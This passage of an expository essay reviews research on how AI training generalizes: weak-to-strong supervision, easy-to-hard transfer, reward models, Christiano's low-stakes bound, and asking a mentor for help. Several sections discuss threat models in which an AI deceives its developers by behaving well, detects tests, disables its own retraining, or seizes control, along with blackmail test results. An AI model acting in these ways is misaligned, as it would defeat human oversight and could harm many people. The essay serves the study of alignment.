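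student's accuracy = w · r + (1 − w) · (1 − c)

If w is 60%, r is 95% and c is 55%, this comes to 57% + 18% = 75%. A student that copied every label would be right 60% of the time and recover none of the gap.

However, training rewards the student for copying its supervisor. Measured against the supervisor's labels, a student that predicts them perfectly scores 100%, while one that always gives the right answer scores 60%. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels was enough to make training favour the intended goal, but here the intended goal scores lower than copying. Burns and colleagues note that a student with unlimited data should end up copying its supervisor exactly.

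The students did better than that partly because their training was short. Burns and colleagues also think a large pretrained model already has most of the ability it needs, so the labels mainly indicate which ability to use. In support of this, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. But when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell within its first pass through the data. It seems to have learned the task first and the supervisor's mistakes afterwards.

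The confidence method in the table weakens the pull of the labels. It trains the student towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) · supervisor's label + α · student's own answer

where α is usually about a half. This helps if the student is usually right when the two disagree, but it can do harm if the student is usually wrong.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that the confidence method can help or hurt when used with publicly available models. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, supervised a model with 14 billion parameters. On science questions, the method raised the share of the gap recovered from 46% to 61%. On yes-or-no questions about a passage of text, it lowered the share from 4% to −11%, so the student did worse than its supervisor.

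Their own method trains the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, and uses the supervisor's labels mainly when it can't. This recovered 65% of the gap on the science questions and 15% on the passages. But training the student to make this prediction requires other questions that come with correct answers.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers could instead train only on questions that people can answer reliably. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They used a measure much like OpenAI's, except that it starts from the large model's own accuracy before any training on the task:

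supervision gap recovered = (trained on easy − untrained) ÷ (trained on hard − untrained)

All three accuracies are on hard questions. The material covered school and university science, general knowledge and arithmetic. Training on easy questions usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap.

In many of these tests, "training" only meant putting about ten examples in the prompt. Ten high-school questions cannot teach a model university chemistry, so Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model gained in pretraining. This supports the objection, because it suggests that broad data can supply the ability and a few reliable human labels can direct it. Easy questions are also less likely to have wrong labels. In one test, easy data worked better than hard data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

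The benefit shrank as the training material got easier relative to the test questions. On university questions, training on eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade science recovered 57%.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute the optimistic reading. They object that earlier work mostly measured how hard questions are for people. They instead collected the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions and estimated difficulty with a formula from educational testing:

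chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance when the two are equal, 73% when its ability is 1 higher, and 12% when its ability is 2 lower. The difficulty scores had little to do with human measures such as school grade.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each set into ten groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the others. Accuracy improved mostly on groups close in difficulty to the training group. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models ended up less accurate than before training.

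The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Both found that the benefit of training on easy data shrinks as the test data gets harder relative to the training data. They also use different baselines, since Hase and colleagues compare easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compare it with no training. If even hard training helps only slightly, easy training can provide nearly all of that benefit and still barely improve on no training.

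For tasks beyond human ability, the division that matters is between questions people can grade and questions they can't, which is closer to what Hase and colleagues measured. The newer result is still a reason for caution, because questions that are too hard for people may also be hard for models.

### From poor answers to good ones

People may be able to tell a bad answer from a worse one but unable to pick the best of several excellent ones. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested reward models on 69 distribution shifts, some of which represent this problem. In one, the training examples paired a program that had one bug with another that had at least four, and the test used better programs. Other shifts went from easy instructions to hard ones, where an instruction counted as harder if fewer English speakers could judge the answers.

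Reward models generalized surprisingly well across many large changes of subject. One trained on programming questions chose the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

But tests designed to expose mistakes showed that the models had not reliably learned to prefer answers that follow instructions. When an instruction included an offer of $100 for disobeying it, for example, models often preferred the disobedient answer. Across all the shifts, the main model was right on 66% of test examples, but it agreed on 70% with a crude rule that picks whichever answer the original language model assigns a higher probability.

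Good answers are often also probable, so many ordinary examples don't distinguish the rule from the intended standard. The researchers could not establish that the models were using this rule, and they suspect that training draws on whatever features are common in web text. Relying on either the rule or those features would be a serious problem in tasks beyond human ability, where a reward model might give an excellent answer a low score because no person would have written it.

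Larger models generalised better across changes of subject, but not on the tests designed to expose mistakes. Clymer and colleagues then selected 15 shifts between training and test data for which ordinary training had worked poorly, including one from low-quality to high-quality answers and two from easy to hard instructions. The best of seven training methods did about as well as guessing, or worse, on six of the 15.

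Even a good average would not be enough if developers used the reward model to train another system, because that system could learn to produce the answers the reward model misjudges. The adversary in Go similarly learned to reach the positions KataGo misjudged.

### When the supervisor is on unfamiliar ground

OpenAI's supervisor models had trained on the same kinds of question they later labelled, an advantage that people judging superhuman work would not have. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) compares these people to a radiologist who is used to one scanner and has to read images from another.

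They trained a supervisor on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had it label the damaged ones in ImageNet-C. On 11 of the 19 kinds of damage, the student ended up less accurate than its supervisor. Further tests used shifts that occur in practice:

| Pictures | Supervisor | Student, plain training | Student, proposed remedy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |
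| Wild animals, new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples, new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

The same large model reached 94.8% on the wild animals when trained on correct labels, but only 46.8% when trained on the supervisor's. Broad pretraining had given it the ability to do the task, but the supervisor's labels failed to bring it out.

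The results on text were less discouraging. Students still did slightly better than their supervisors when the supervisors had trained on product reviews by other people, or on medical exam questions from another country.

The proposed remedy, called RAVEN, uses several supervisors:

1. Train several small models that differ only in their random starting points.
2. Start the student on examples where all the supervisors agree.
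3. Move on to all the examples, using a weighted average of the supervisors' answers as the label.
4. Keep adjusting the weights as the student learns, so that supervisors whose answers fit better with the student's own count for more.

Supervisors that are equally good on familiar data can differ a lot on unfamiliar data, so it helps to choose between them. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even though it had no correct answers to check them against.

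The paper reports that the remedy recovered a larger share of the gap than the best alternative, with relative gains of 55% for pictures, 57% for text classification and 33% for predicting preferences. For pictures, the share rose from about 10% to about 16%, so most of the gap remained. The remedy did much better on the product reviews, where one student improved from 68.6% to 71.1%, with a ceiling of 72.2%.

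RAVEN cannot correct a mistake that all its supervisors make. A weighted average of identical wrong answers is still wrong, and because the supervisors agree, the student trains on that answer from the start. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that changing the random starting point may not reproduce the variety found among human experts. It seems just as likely that people would vary less than the supervisors, since people judging something entirely new may well share the same blind spots.

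### Learning from a weaker model's improvement

A stronger model can learn more from a weaker model's improvement during training than from the weaker model's answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning. It scored 51.3% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school contest. Training a larger model to imitate the small one lowered the larger model's score from 56.7% to about 50%.

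The researchers then compared the small model with its own earlier version. For each possible next piece of an answer, they calculated

signal = log(probability after training) − log(probability before)

The signal is positive if reinforcement learning made the small model more likely to write that piece, and negative if it made it less likely. If the likelihood didn't change, the signal is zero, so the larger model doesn't learn habits the small model had before reinforcement learning. With this signal, the larger model's score rose from 56.7% to 63.1%.

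This works because, under standard assumptions about reinforcement learning,

signal for a whole answer = reward ÷ β − a constant for each question

where β is a fixed number that controls how far training could move the small model from its starting point. The two versions of the small model therefore preserve the reward that produced the improvement. In these experiments, that reward came from mathematical answers that a program could check. If it came from people who overrated convincing but harmful policies, the signal would teach the larger model to prefer those policies too.

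### Without the correct answers

In all these experiments, Burns and colleagues had the correct answers, which they used to train the supervisors, set the ceiling and measure the students. They also consulted the answers many times while choosing methods, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks to guard against picking methods that worked only by luck. For a task beyond human ability with no way to check the answers, nobody could calculate the performance gap recovered, because both the student's accuracy and the ceiling would be unknown.

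Developers could still compare the student's answers with people's. Suppose people are right on a share w of yes-or-no questions and the student disagrees with them on a share D. Each disagreement either corrects a mistake or introduces one, so

w − D ≤ student's accuracy ≤ w + D

The student in the earlier example that was right 75% of the time disagreed with its supervisor on 21% of questions. If the supervisors had been people who were right 60% of the time, that figure would show only that the student's accuracy was between 39% and 81%. The student would score 79% when marked against their answers, while one that copied all their answers, including the mistakes, would score 100%. Choosing the student with the higher score would therefore mean choosing one that was right 60% of the time over one that was right 75% of the time.

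Human mistakes may also be easier for a model to copy than a small model's mistakes. Language models learn from so much human writing that a superhuman one would probably be very good at predicting what a human judge would say. OpenAI's students had no comparable training data from the small models that supervised them. Burns and colleagues think this may have made their results too optimistic. In early experiments, they found that students generalised better when the supervisor's mistakes were harder to imitate.

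Their students had another advantage, because their pretraining data probably included examples of people doing similar tasks well. No such examples would exist for a task that no person can do. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this by testing an image model pretrained on unlabelled pictures. It became considerably more accurate than its supervisor, so a student can sometimes outperform its supervisor without correct labels in its pretraining data. But people recognise such pictures easily, and the researchers still had correct labels to test the student against.

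They suggest an experiment in which third-grade children supervise a strong model. The supervisor's mistakes would then be human ones rather than a small model's, and adults could measure how many of them the strong model had learned to reject. The experiment would still not cover questions that adults cannot answer, and Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. On some questions people have no settled judgement, so there would be no agreed answer for the strong model to recover.

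## Retraining during use, and the decisions it cannot cover

In most of the cases so far, developers tried to cover unfamiliar situations before a system met them. They could instead release the system, record the situations it meets and keep retraining it on those. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), has described when this would be enough. His argument is probably the best way to repair the objection, because nobody has to foresee the situations.

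### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. A program that recommends films is one example. When a new kind of film becomes popular, the program may recommend the wrong ones for a week, but viewers lose at most a few evenings, and the developers can retrain it on that week's viewing.

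The objection then becomes:

1. A system in use will meet unfamiliar situations and will fail in some of them.
2. Developers keep retraining it on the situations it meets, so each kind is unfamiliar only for a while.
3. If no single failure costs much, the failures that happen before retraining add up to little.

Christiano makes the last step precise by comparing the system with an equally capable one that is aligned from the start. Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the most that any one decision can cost, and k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on a given one. The aim is that

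total loss compared with the aligned system ≤ a constant · ρ · k · √T

Because of the square root, the loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero the longer the system is in use. If the constant is 1 and each good decision is worth 1, the formula gives:

| Most one decision can cost (ρ) | Delay (k) | Decisions (T) | Limit on total loss | Limit per decision |
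|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 million | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 million | 1 million | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 million | 100 million | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 0.1 |

With ρ at 1,000, the limit after a million decisions is a hundred times the combined value of all the decisions, so it guarantees nothing useful. Developers could bring the average back down to 0.1, but that would take a trillion decisions and could involve losses of up to 100 billion along the way.

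### Where the bound comes from

The square root comes from the theory of online learning, which studies systems that learn while they act. Each retraining moves the system a little towards better behaviour. If the steps are too small, the system takes a long time to improve. If they are too large, it overreacts to whatever happened most recently. With a step size of η, the standard proof gives

total loss ≤ A/η + B · η · T

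where A depends on how far the system starts from the ideal and B on how strongly one decision can push it. The best step size makes the two terms equal. Their sum is then 2√(A · B · T), which grows with the square root of T.

This proof treats decisions separately, but real decisions affect later ones. Christiano deals with this by handing over decisions one at a time:

1. Suppose an aligned system makes every decision, and note the expected result.
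2. Let the real system make the first decision and the aligned system make all the others. The result gets worse by at most ρ.
3. Hand over the next decision as well, and continue until the real system makes them all.
4. The total loss is the sum of these changes, and training can work on reducing each one.

So ρ includes everything that follows from a decision, even if the system behaves perfectly afterwards. A decision that lets a system disable its own retraining has a very large ρ, however minor it looks at the time.

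Mathematicians have proved the square-root bound only for convex losses, where steps that reduce the error lead towards the lowest possible error. A neural network's loss is not convex, so training may settle on a network that is much worse than the best one. Christiano argues that something like the bound should hold anyway. Whatever keeps training from finding the best network should affect aligned and unaligned networks alike, so the fair comparison is with the best network that training can find. This argument works only if aligned networks are not much harder to find than unaligned ones. He thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this view, and he was prepared to change his mind.

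The Go results fit it less well. KataGo's developers retrained it on ring attacks for well over a year, and a new attacker still won more than half of its games against KataGo. An opponent that keeps searching for weaknesses is an unusually hard test, but this shows that correction can be slow even when mistakes do little harm and the rules determine who won.

Christiano uses the low-stakes setting to isolate one part of the alignment problem, finding something good to train for, and does not claim that all real decisions are low-stakes. He thinks a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people did not understand well enough to mark as bad. It seems premature to say that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem, as a later reviewer of the proposal thought, because OpenAI's own graders rewarded some cheating before the Hugging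 Face attack.

### Chances to seize control

The bound is no help when a single decision could destroy everything the system would otherwise produce. If each of the T decisions is worth 1, their total value is T, so ρ is at least T. The limit on losses is then at least k · T · √T, which is more than the total value. After a real catastrophe, there might also be nobody left to retrain the system.

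Eliezer Yudkowsky expects very capable AI systems to face decisions like this. In point 10 of his list of reasons for pessimism, published by MIRI, he argues that developers cannot let a system try something lethal, see whether it kills the operators and then mark the attempt as wrong. They have to train it in conditions where even a badly aligned system could not do great harm. Its good behaviour then has to carry over, on the first try, to conditions where a badly aligned system could do great harm.

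Yudkowsky gives several reasons why safe training would differ a lot from dangerous use. Failing at some tasks a million times would be too expensive, so developers would have to train on cheaper substitutes even if the real task were safe. Greater intelligence also gives a system new options and new ways of thinking, as in Ngo's example of a model that grows more capable while its environment stays the same. Some problems may not appear in weaker systems. For example, a system has no reason to consider overthrowing its developers until it seems able to succeed.

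He also tries to estimate how many problems would appear late. He expects one problem to be a system that behaves well to deceive its developers. If nothing else is known about the order in which problems appear, he suggests treating this one as the median, so about half of the others would first appear after it. This is a guess, and choosing a different problem would give a different fraction.

Developers can try to produce such problems early, in a laboratory, as Anthropic did with its blackmail tests. Yudkowsky accepts that this helps. But developers would have to predict the problems and reproduce them realistically, and their solutions would have to keep working in much more capable systems. Realism is harder to achieve when models can detect that they are being tested.

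Yudkowsky's view overlaps with the repaired objection. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out how to align such systems within about a hundred years. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often treats this as if nobody could learn from experiments and failures beforehand. Yudkowsky does accept in his list that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems. Their main disagreement is over how much of that information will still apply to stronger ones.

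Carlsmith calls the difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". He distinguishes safe inputs, which developers can use in training and tests, from dangerous ones, where a system could seize control if it tried. Developers want the system never to try, but they can't check this directly without giving it a real chance to seize control.

He thinks succeeding on a first critical try might not be so hard by itself. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him if given the chance, although Bob has never had one. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. These examples show that such success is possible, but both involve advantages that developers of advanced AI may lack. People know a great deal about how other people behave, and the moon landing relied on well-understood physics and on earlier flights that rehearsed most of the journey.

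Carlsmith's other reason for hope is more useful. A system does not have to behave well in every dangerous situation anyone could imagine, only in the ones it actually meets. Suppose it meets n real chances to seize control and would take each with probability q. Then

chance of a catastrophe = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in 1,000, the chance is about 5% for 50 opportunities and 0.5% for five. Developers may be unable to measure q, but they can reduce n, the number of opportunities, by restricting the system's access to money, computers and people. This resembles keeping driverless cars off flooded roads. Limiting opportunities becomes harder as systems improve, because a system that is very good at hacking or persuasion may find an opportunity in work that used to be safe. Carlsmith points out that developers then also have fewer safe situations in which to test the system.

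He lists five things that make the leap from safe to dangerous situations harder:

- Developers may be unable to tell whether behaviour is good even in safe situations.
- They may recognise bad behaviour and still be unable to train it away, as with jailbreaks.
- They may lack access to some safe situations, such as tasks that take many months or depend on inventions nobody has made.
- The system may be working against their tests.
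- They may not understand how it reasons.

Carlsmith, however, emphasises how much developers can learn by experiment. They can run the same system through an enormous number of safe situations, changing one detail at a time, and repeat the tests after every change in training, which no employer could do with a human candidate. If the system follows instructions in all the safe situations, and developers can establish that it is not faking, they can study moves between safe situations that resemble the final move to an unsafe one. They would still have to predict how the system will behave after that final move, but it would not be trying to mislead them. An initial success would also give them some evidence about the method and a capable system to help with later steps.

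This picture is more hopeful than Yudkowsky's and is reasonable, but most of it depends on being able to rule out faking. Carlsmith admits that the available approaches could easily fail.

### Systems that outpace their correction

Retraining also has to keep up with the situations that arise. Suppose a new kind of situation arises every m decisions and makes up most of the system's work until the next one, and that the system handles it badly until developers retrain it k decisions later. Then

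share of decisions made before correction ≈ k/m, for m larger than k

If k is 100, the share is 1% when a new kind arises every 10,000 decisions and 50% when one arises every 200. If new kinds arise every 100 decisions or more often, correction always comes too late.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues that future systems may speed up this process themselves. He describes open-ended learning as producing new ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. Go programs do something similar, but only because the rules determine who won. People can also judge whether an idea makes sense in fields without such rules or a checker, and Byrnes expects AI systems to learn to do this eventually.

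Such a system would keep discovering options its developers had never considered, and might come to think about its goals in new terms. To illustrate this, Byrnes imagines a minor god called Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them a liking for sweet food, an aversion to pain and an interest in exploring. She tests them in the Africa of that time, and the design works well. When she returns today, many of the drives are still there, but people use contraception, drink cola and explore imaginary landscapes in video games. Their brains are much the same as before, but their knowledge and the things they have built have changed.

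It is unclear whether Ev should be pleased, since humans have also become very numerous. Byrnes argues that she would be surprised, and that developers might be surprised in the same way. Her creations, rather than an outside event, caused the distribution shift by doing what she had made them able to do.

Ev was away for 100,000 years, but developers can watch a system constantly, inspect its workings and correct it often, which keeps k small. Byrnes accepts that this helps. He thinks the problem would disappear if people understood everything the system understood, at every step, and kept correcting it. But people would then have to follow each new idea before the system could build on it, so it could work only a little faster than they could. Developers who wanted it to do research ten times faster would have to let it build on ideas they had not yet understood.

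One reader replied that capabilities seem to grow gradually, so developers can learn from each generation of models and add whatever was missing from the training data. Byrnes answered that this growth came from people supplying more data, larger networks and better training methods. He thinks a system that learned without such help would be a new development, and developers could infer little about it from the gradual progress before it. He allows that the change might not be sudden and could take a couple of years.

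When Byrnes wrote this in 2025, he noted that AI had not yet proved a long-standing conjecture by itself, and warned that this might soon be out of date. Astra has since proved one about trees. Byrnes also claimed more broadly that the models of the time could build on new ideas only within a single working session or when developers retrained them, and one proof does not settle whether that has changed.

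The bound is also limited because its standard proof compares a system with one fixed ideal. If the system keeps becoming more capable, the ideal moves, because an aligned version would become more capable too. Christiano expects similar proofs to cover this case, and they can if the ideal moves slowly enough. But if it keeps moving at a steady pace, the total loss can grow in proportion to T, and the average loss then never approaches zero.

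### A plan that nobody has judged

Even when mistakes do little harm and retraining is quick, somebody has to supply the right answer. Christiano first assumes that developers can calculate exactly how good each decision was. He acknowledges that they can't, since the best choice may depend on facts that will not emerge for years, and proposes aiming for the best result in expectation. But even people who know all the facts may have no opinion about the result.

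In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Stuart Armstrong describes a hypothetical AI chief executive, trained on examples of good and bad business decisions to maximise a company's share price. The system decides to make partly conscious teddy bears, grown in part from cloned human brain tissue, that act as companions and personal assistants. The company hands out prototypes at its annual shareholder meeting, and the system has planned what follows. The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes. The shares are now worthless, but the shareholders gain great prestige from owning the only such teddies in existence. The teddies also turn out to be good listeners and manage their owners' social media very well.

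The plan surprises people partly because it benefits the shareholders without raising the share price, but somebody could put a rough value on the teddies and compare it with the loss. It also raises the question of whether making the teddies is moral, which is harder to settle because hardly anyone has thought about it. Armstrong could imagine deciding either way. He is uneasy about the brain tissue, but notes that people keep pets, and he would want to know whether the teddies can suffer.

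Like the fox in the pet app example, this situation is new to people as well as outside the system's training data. If developers added the teddies to the next round of training, they would have to choose a label, and Armstrong thinks they might approve if they thought of pets first but not if they thought of slavery first. Retraining would then teach the system whichever answer they happened to reach.

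People extend their values to new cases, and Armstrong thinks they usually avoid absurd conclusions. He wants AI systems to learn this skill because a very capable system would need it constantly. Almost any large plan has side effects that nobody has considered, and the system would have to decide which to accept and which to spend resources on preventing. One reader pointed out that people can also form a view by living with a new thing for a while. This works well when they can still change course. But in this example the teddies would already exist, and if they could suffer, ending the experiment would raise another moral question.

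Plans like this may also arise more often than chance would suggest. *Value generalisation theory of change* argues that a system trying hard to maximise a goal will search the goal's odd edge cases, where a high score is least likely to bring the result people wanted. A count of the strange situations that arose under an earlier, weaker system would therefore underestimate how often a stronger one would produce them.

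### Whether values extend as easily as skills

The repaired objection would need less retraining if good values carried over to new situations without it. But Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), expects a system's capabilities to generalise better than its alignment. At some point, he argues, the system will be competent in situations far from its training, but its good behaviour will not carry over to them.

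Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), disputes this. He argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so the ability to judge should extend further. As evidence, he notes that reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the systems they guide. Sometimes the reward model is a single simple layer on top of a large network.

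Byrnes gives the example that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. People can have preferences about things nobody can yet do, so an AI system that learned those preferences could apply them to abilities far beyond its teachers' own. If this is right, human-made data could cover the values needed for superhuman work without containing any examples of that work.

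This argument is strong for cases like the plague, where the new ability leads to an outcome that people already understand, but weaker for the teddies, where the outcome itself is new. The evidence about small reward models is also weaker than it sounds. A single layer can be enough because the large network beneath it has already done most of the processing needed to understand the answer. Reward models also did poorly in OpenAI's experiments with weak supervisors.

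Byrnes's main reply is that knowing what people want differs from being reliably motivated by it. He agrees that a system with a firm wish to be helpful could apply it to a wide range of situations, but he doubts that training would produce a wish firm enough to survive repeated changes in the system's ideas and options. He also thinks obedience may not be enough. Governments already fund research on dangerous viruses that he considers far too risky, so an AI system that followed their preferences would help with it. A system that questioned those preferences would need some other source of good judgement, and the ability to learn what people want would not provide one.

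*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, gives another reason why values might need more correction than skills. Suppose a model trains on logarithm problems whose answers nearly always begin with a 2, and it learns to expect this. When it later designs a bridge, its wrong answers will conflict with other calculations, so it can find and fix the fault itself. Now suppose flawed training gives a model a wish to be kind mixed with a wish to make people dependent on it. The model may notice the second wish, but no calculation will fail because of it, so whether the model tries to change depends on what it already values.

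In the terms of the bound, a capable system can correct many faults in its skills without waiting for developers, but faults in its values last at least until the next retraining. This contrast is a little too sharp, because people who feel dependent may complain, and developers can train on the complaints, though only if people notice the problem.

The experimental evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from training a model on documents in which AI behaves well. The documents affected the model's behaviour in tests that resembled them, but the effect faded as the tests became less similar. On more realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. Anthropic had more success training on documents about its constitution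 and on advice about other people's dilemmas. The companies used different models, documents and tests, so the results do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that how well values carry over depends heavily on how developers teach them, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that values carry over better than skills.

### Asking for help

If neither broad data nor retraining can prepare a system for its most important decisions, it might at least recognise them. Plaut proposes a research programme based on this idea in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. He thinks more varied training is probably useful but cannot cover every situation, partly because the world changes in ways that were not possible at the time of training. He also argues that a system cannot always work out the right response from the data it has. For example, if a robot learned to make coffee on an empty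 counter and later finds a vase in the way, nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or unimportant.

A person could watch the robot at all times, but this becomes impractical with many systems, and people may react too slowly. Plaut would rather train systems to notice when they are uncertain or in unfamiliar situations, ask for help, and act cautiously until it comes. One person could then supervise many systems.

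Plaut and his colleagues tried this in CoinRun with the coin moved to a random place. At any moment the agent could ask a mentor to take over and play the rest of the level. Two simple rules worked best. In one, the agent asked when it did not strongly favour any action. In the other, it had a small chance of asking at every step, so it was more likely to ask in levels that took longer. Several more sophisticated ways of detecting unfamiliar images did no better than choosing at random which levels to hand over. Plaut suspects that a small coin in a new place is too subtle a change for these methods, which were developed for other kinds of shift.

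Even the best rules had only moderate success. Asking after a long delay works only because running past the coin does no harm. An agent that did something disastrous in its first few seconds would ask too late.

Results with language models are somewhat better. Plaut's group gave 12 models 144 simulated tool-use tasks and told them to stop if they could not rule out harmful consequences. Another language model graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. With the instruction, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The experiment did not test a safety reminder without the option to stop, so the instruction may have worked partly by reminding the models to be careful.

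There is also a theoretical reason for a system to ask for help. Plaut describes a choice between two actions, where one leads to high reward forever and the other to none. A system that learns only by trial and error can't find out which is which until it is too late. Most proofs about learning avoid this problem by assuming that a system can recover from any mistake, much as Christiano's bound assumes a small ρ. That assumption isn't needed if the system can ask a mentor who knows the right action.

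Plaut and his colleagues prove that an agent with such a mentor can learn safely even if some mistakes are permanent. The agent follows an ordinary learning method in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. As time goes on, two averages approach zero:

- the gap between the mentor's expected reward and the agent's
- the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help

The proof requires that what the agent learns in one situation also applies to similar ones, and that it can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut calls the second requirement unrealistic. It is especially doubtful for high-stakes decisions, because an ordinary request and a chance to take over a company's computers may differ by a single password, and a system that compared the text might not detect anything unusual.

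A badly aligned system might also avoid asking. Plaut replies that he intends the method as part of training, where developers would make the system uncertain about its objective so that it has a reason to ask. He does not intend it to catch a system that already has the wrong goal.

Waymo's cars already ask for help, but requests backed up in San Francisco, and a car in Austin got a wrong answer about a school bus. Plaut accepts that requests could overwhelm the people who answer them, and thinks developers should not use systems for high-stakes work unless someone can at least partly supervise it.

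### When the helper does not know

Plaut's guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance. If the mentor is right about 60% of economic policies, the agent is guaranteed to do nearly that well. It may do better, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Without that guarantee, there is much less reason to use the system for work beyond human ability.

Sometimes the helper is mistaken about the facts, and better information would be enough. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose that developers model what a human evaluator believes about a system's behaviour and use this to interpret the evaluator's feedback. Suppose an official approves a policy because she believes it will reduce unemployment, but the system has good evidence that it won't. Given her belief, her approval can be interpreted as support for reducing unemployment, which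 counts against the policy. This could help when people have clear aims but cannot follow what the system is doing. But a wrong model of her beliefs would lead to the wrong conclusion, and the method is less useful in a case like the teddies, where people have no settled aim to infer.

Plaut says plainly that his approach to asking fails if no mentor is available. For that case, he and a colleague studied agents that can decline to act. Declining always earns 0, and acting earns an unknown amount that may be very negative. The key assumption is that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar. If acting in a fully familiar situation earns r, and the reward can fall by at most L for each unit of distance from it, then

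reward for acting at distance d ≥ r − L · d

If r is 1 and L is 0.5, acting can't do harm up to a distance of 2, but at a distance of 10 the agent could lose 4. The agent therefore explores outwards from what it knows and declines anything too far away. Given enough time, its average reward approaches the best possible.

This procedure is sensible when danger increases gradually and the agent meets situations from a stable distribution, as the proof also assumes. Danger does not increase gradually when the agent gets a chance to seize control, because the possible loss jumps as soon as the chance appears. The distribution is not stable if the system keeps creating new situations, as Byrnes describes.

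Declining to act also has to be safe. A chemistry assistant can decline to design a molecule, but a car that stops in the road may block an ambulance, and a government that rejects every unfamiliar policy during an epidemic is still making a choice. When people do not know the answer, the most useful help they can give may be time to investigate or permission to try something on a small scale. For example, a town can test a new tax for a year before the rest of the country adopts it. If people can neither judge nor reverse a decision, and cannot test it on a small scale, they can only wait, without knowing whether waiting is safe.
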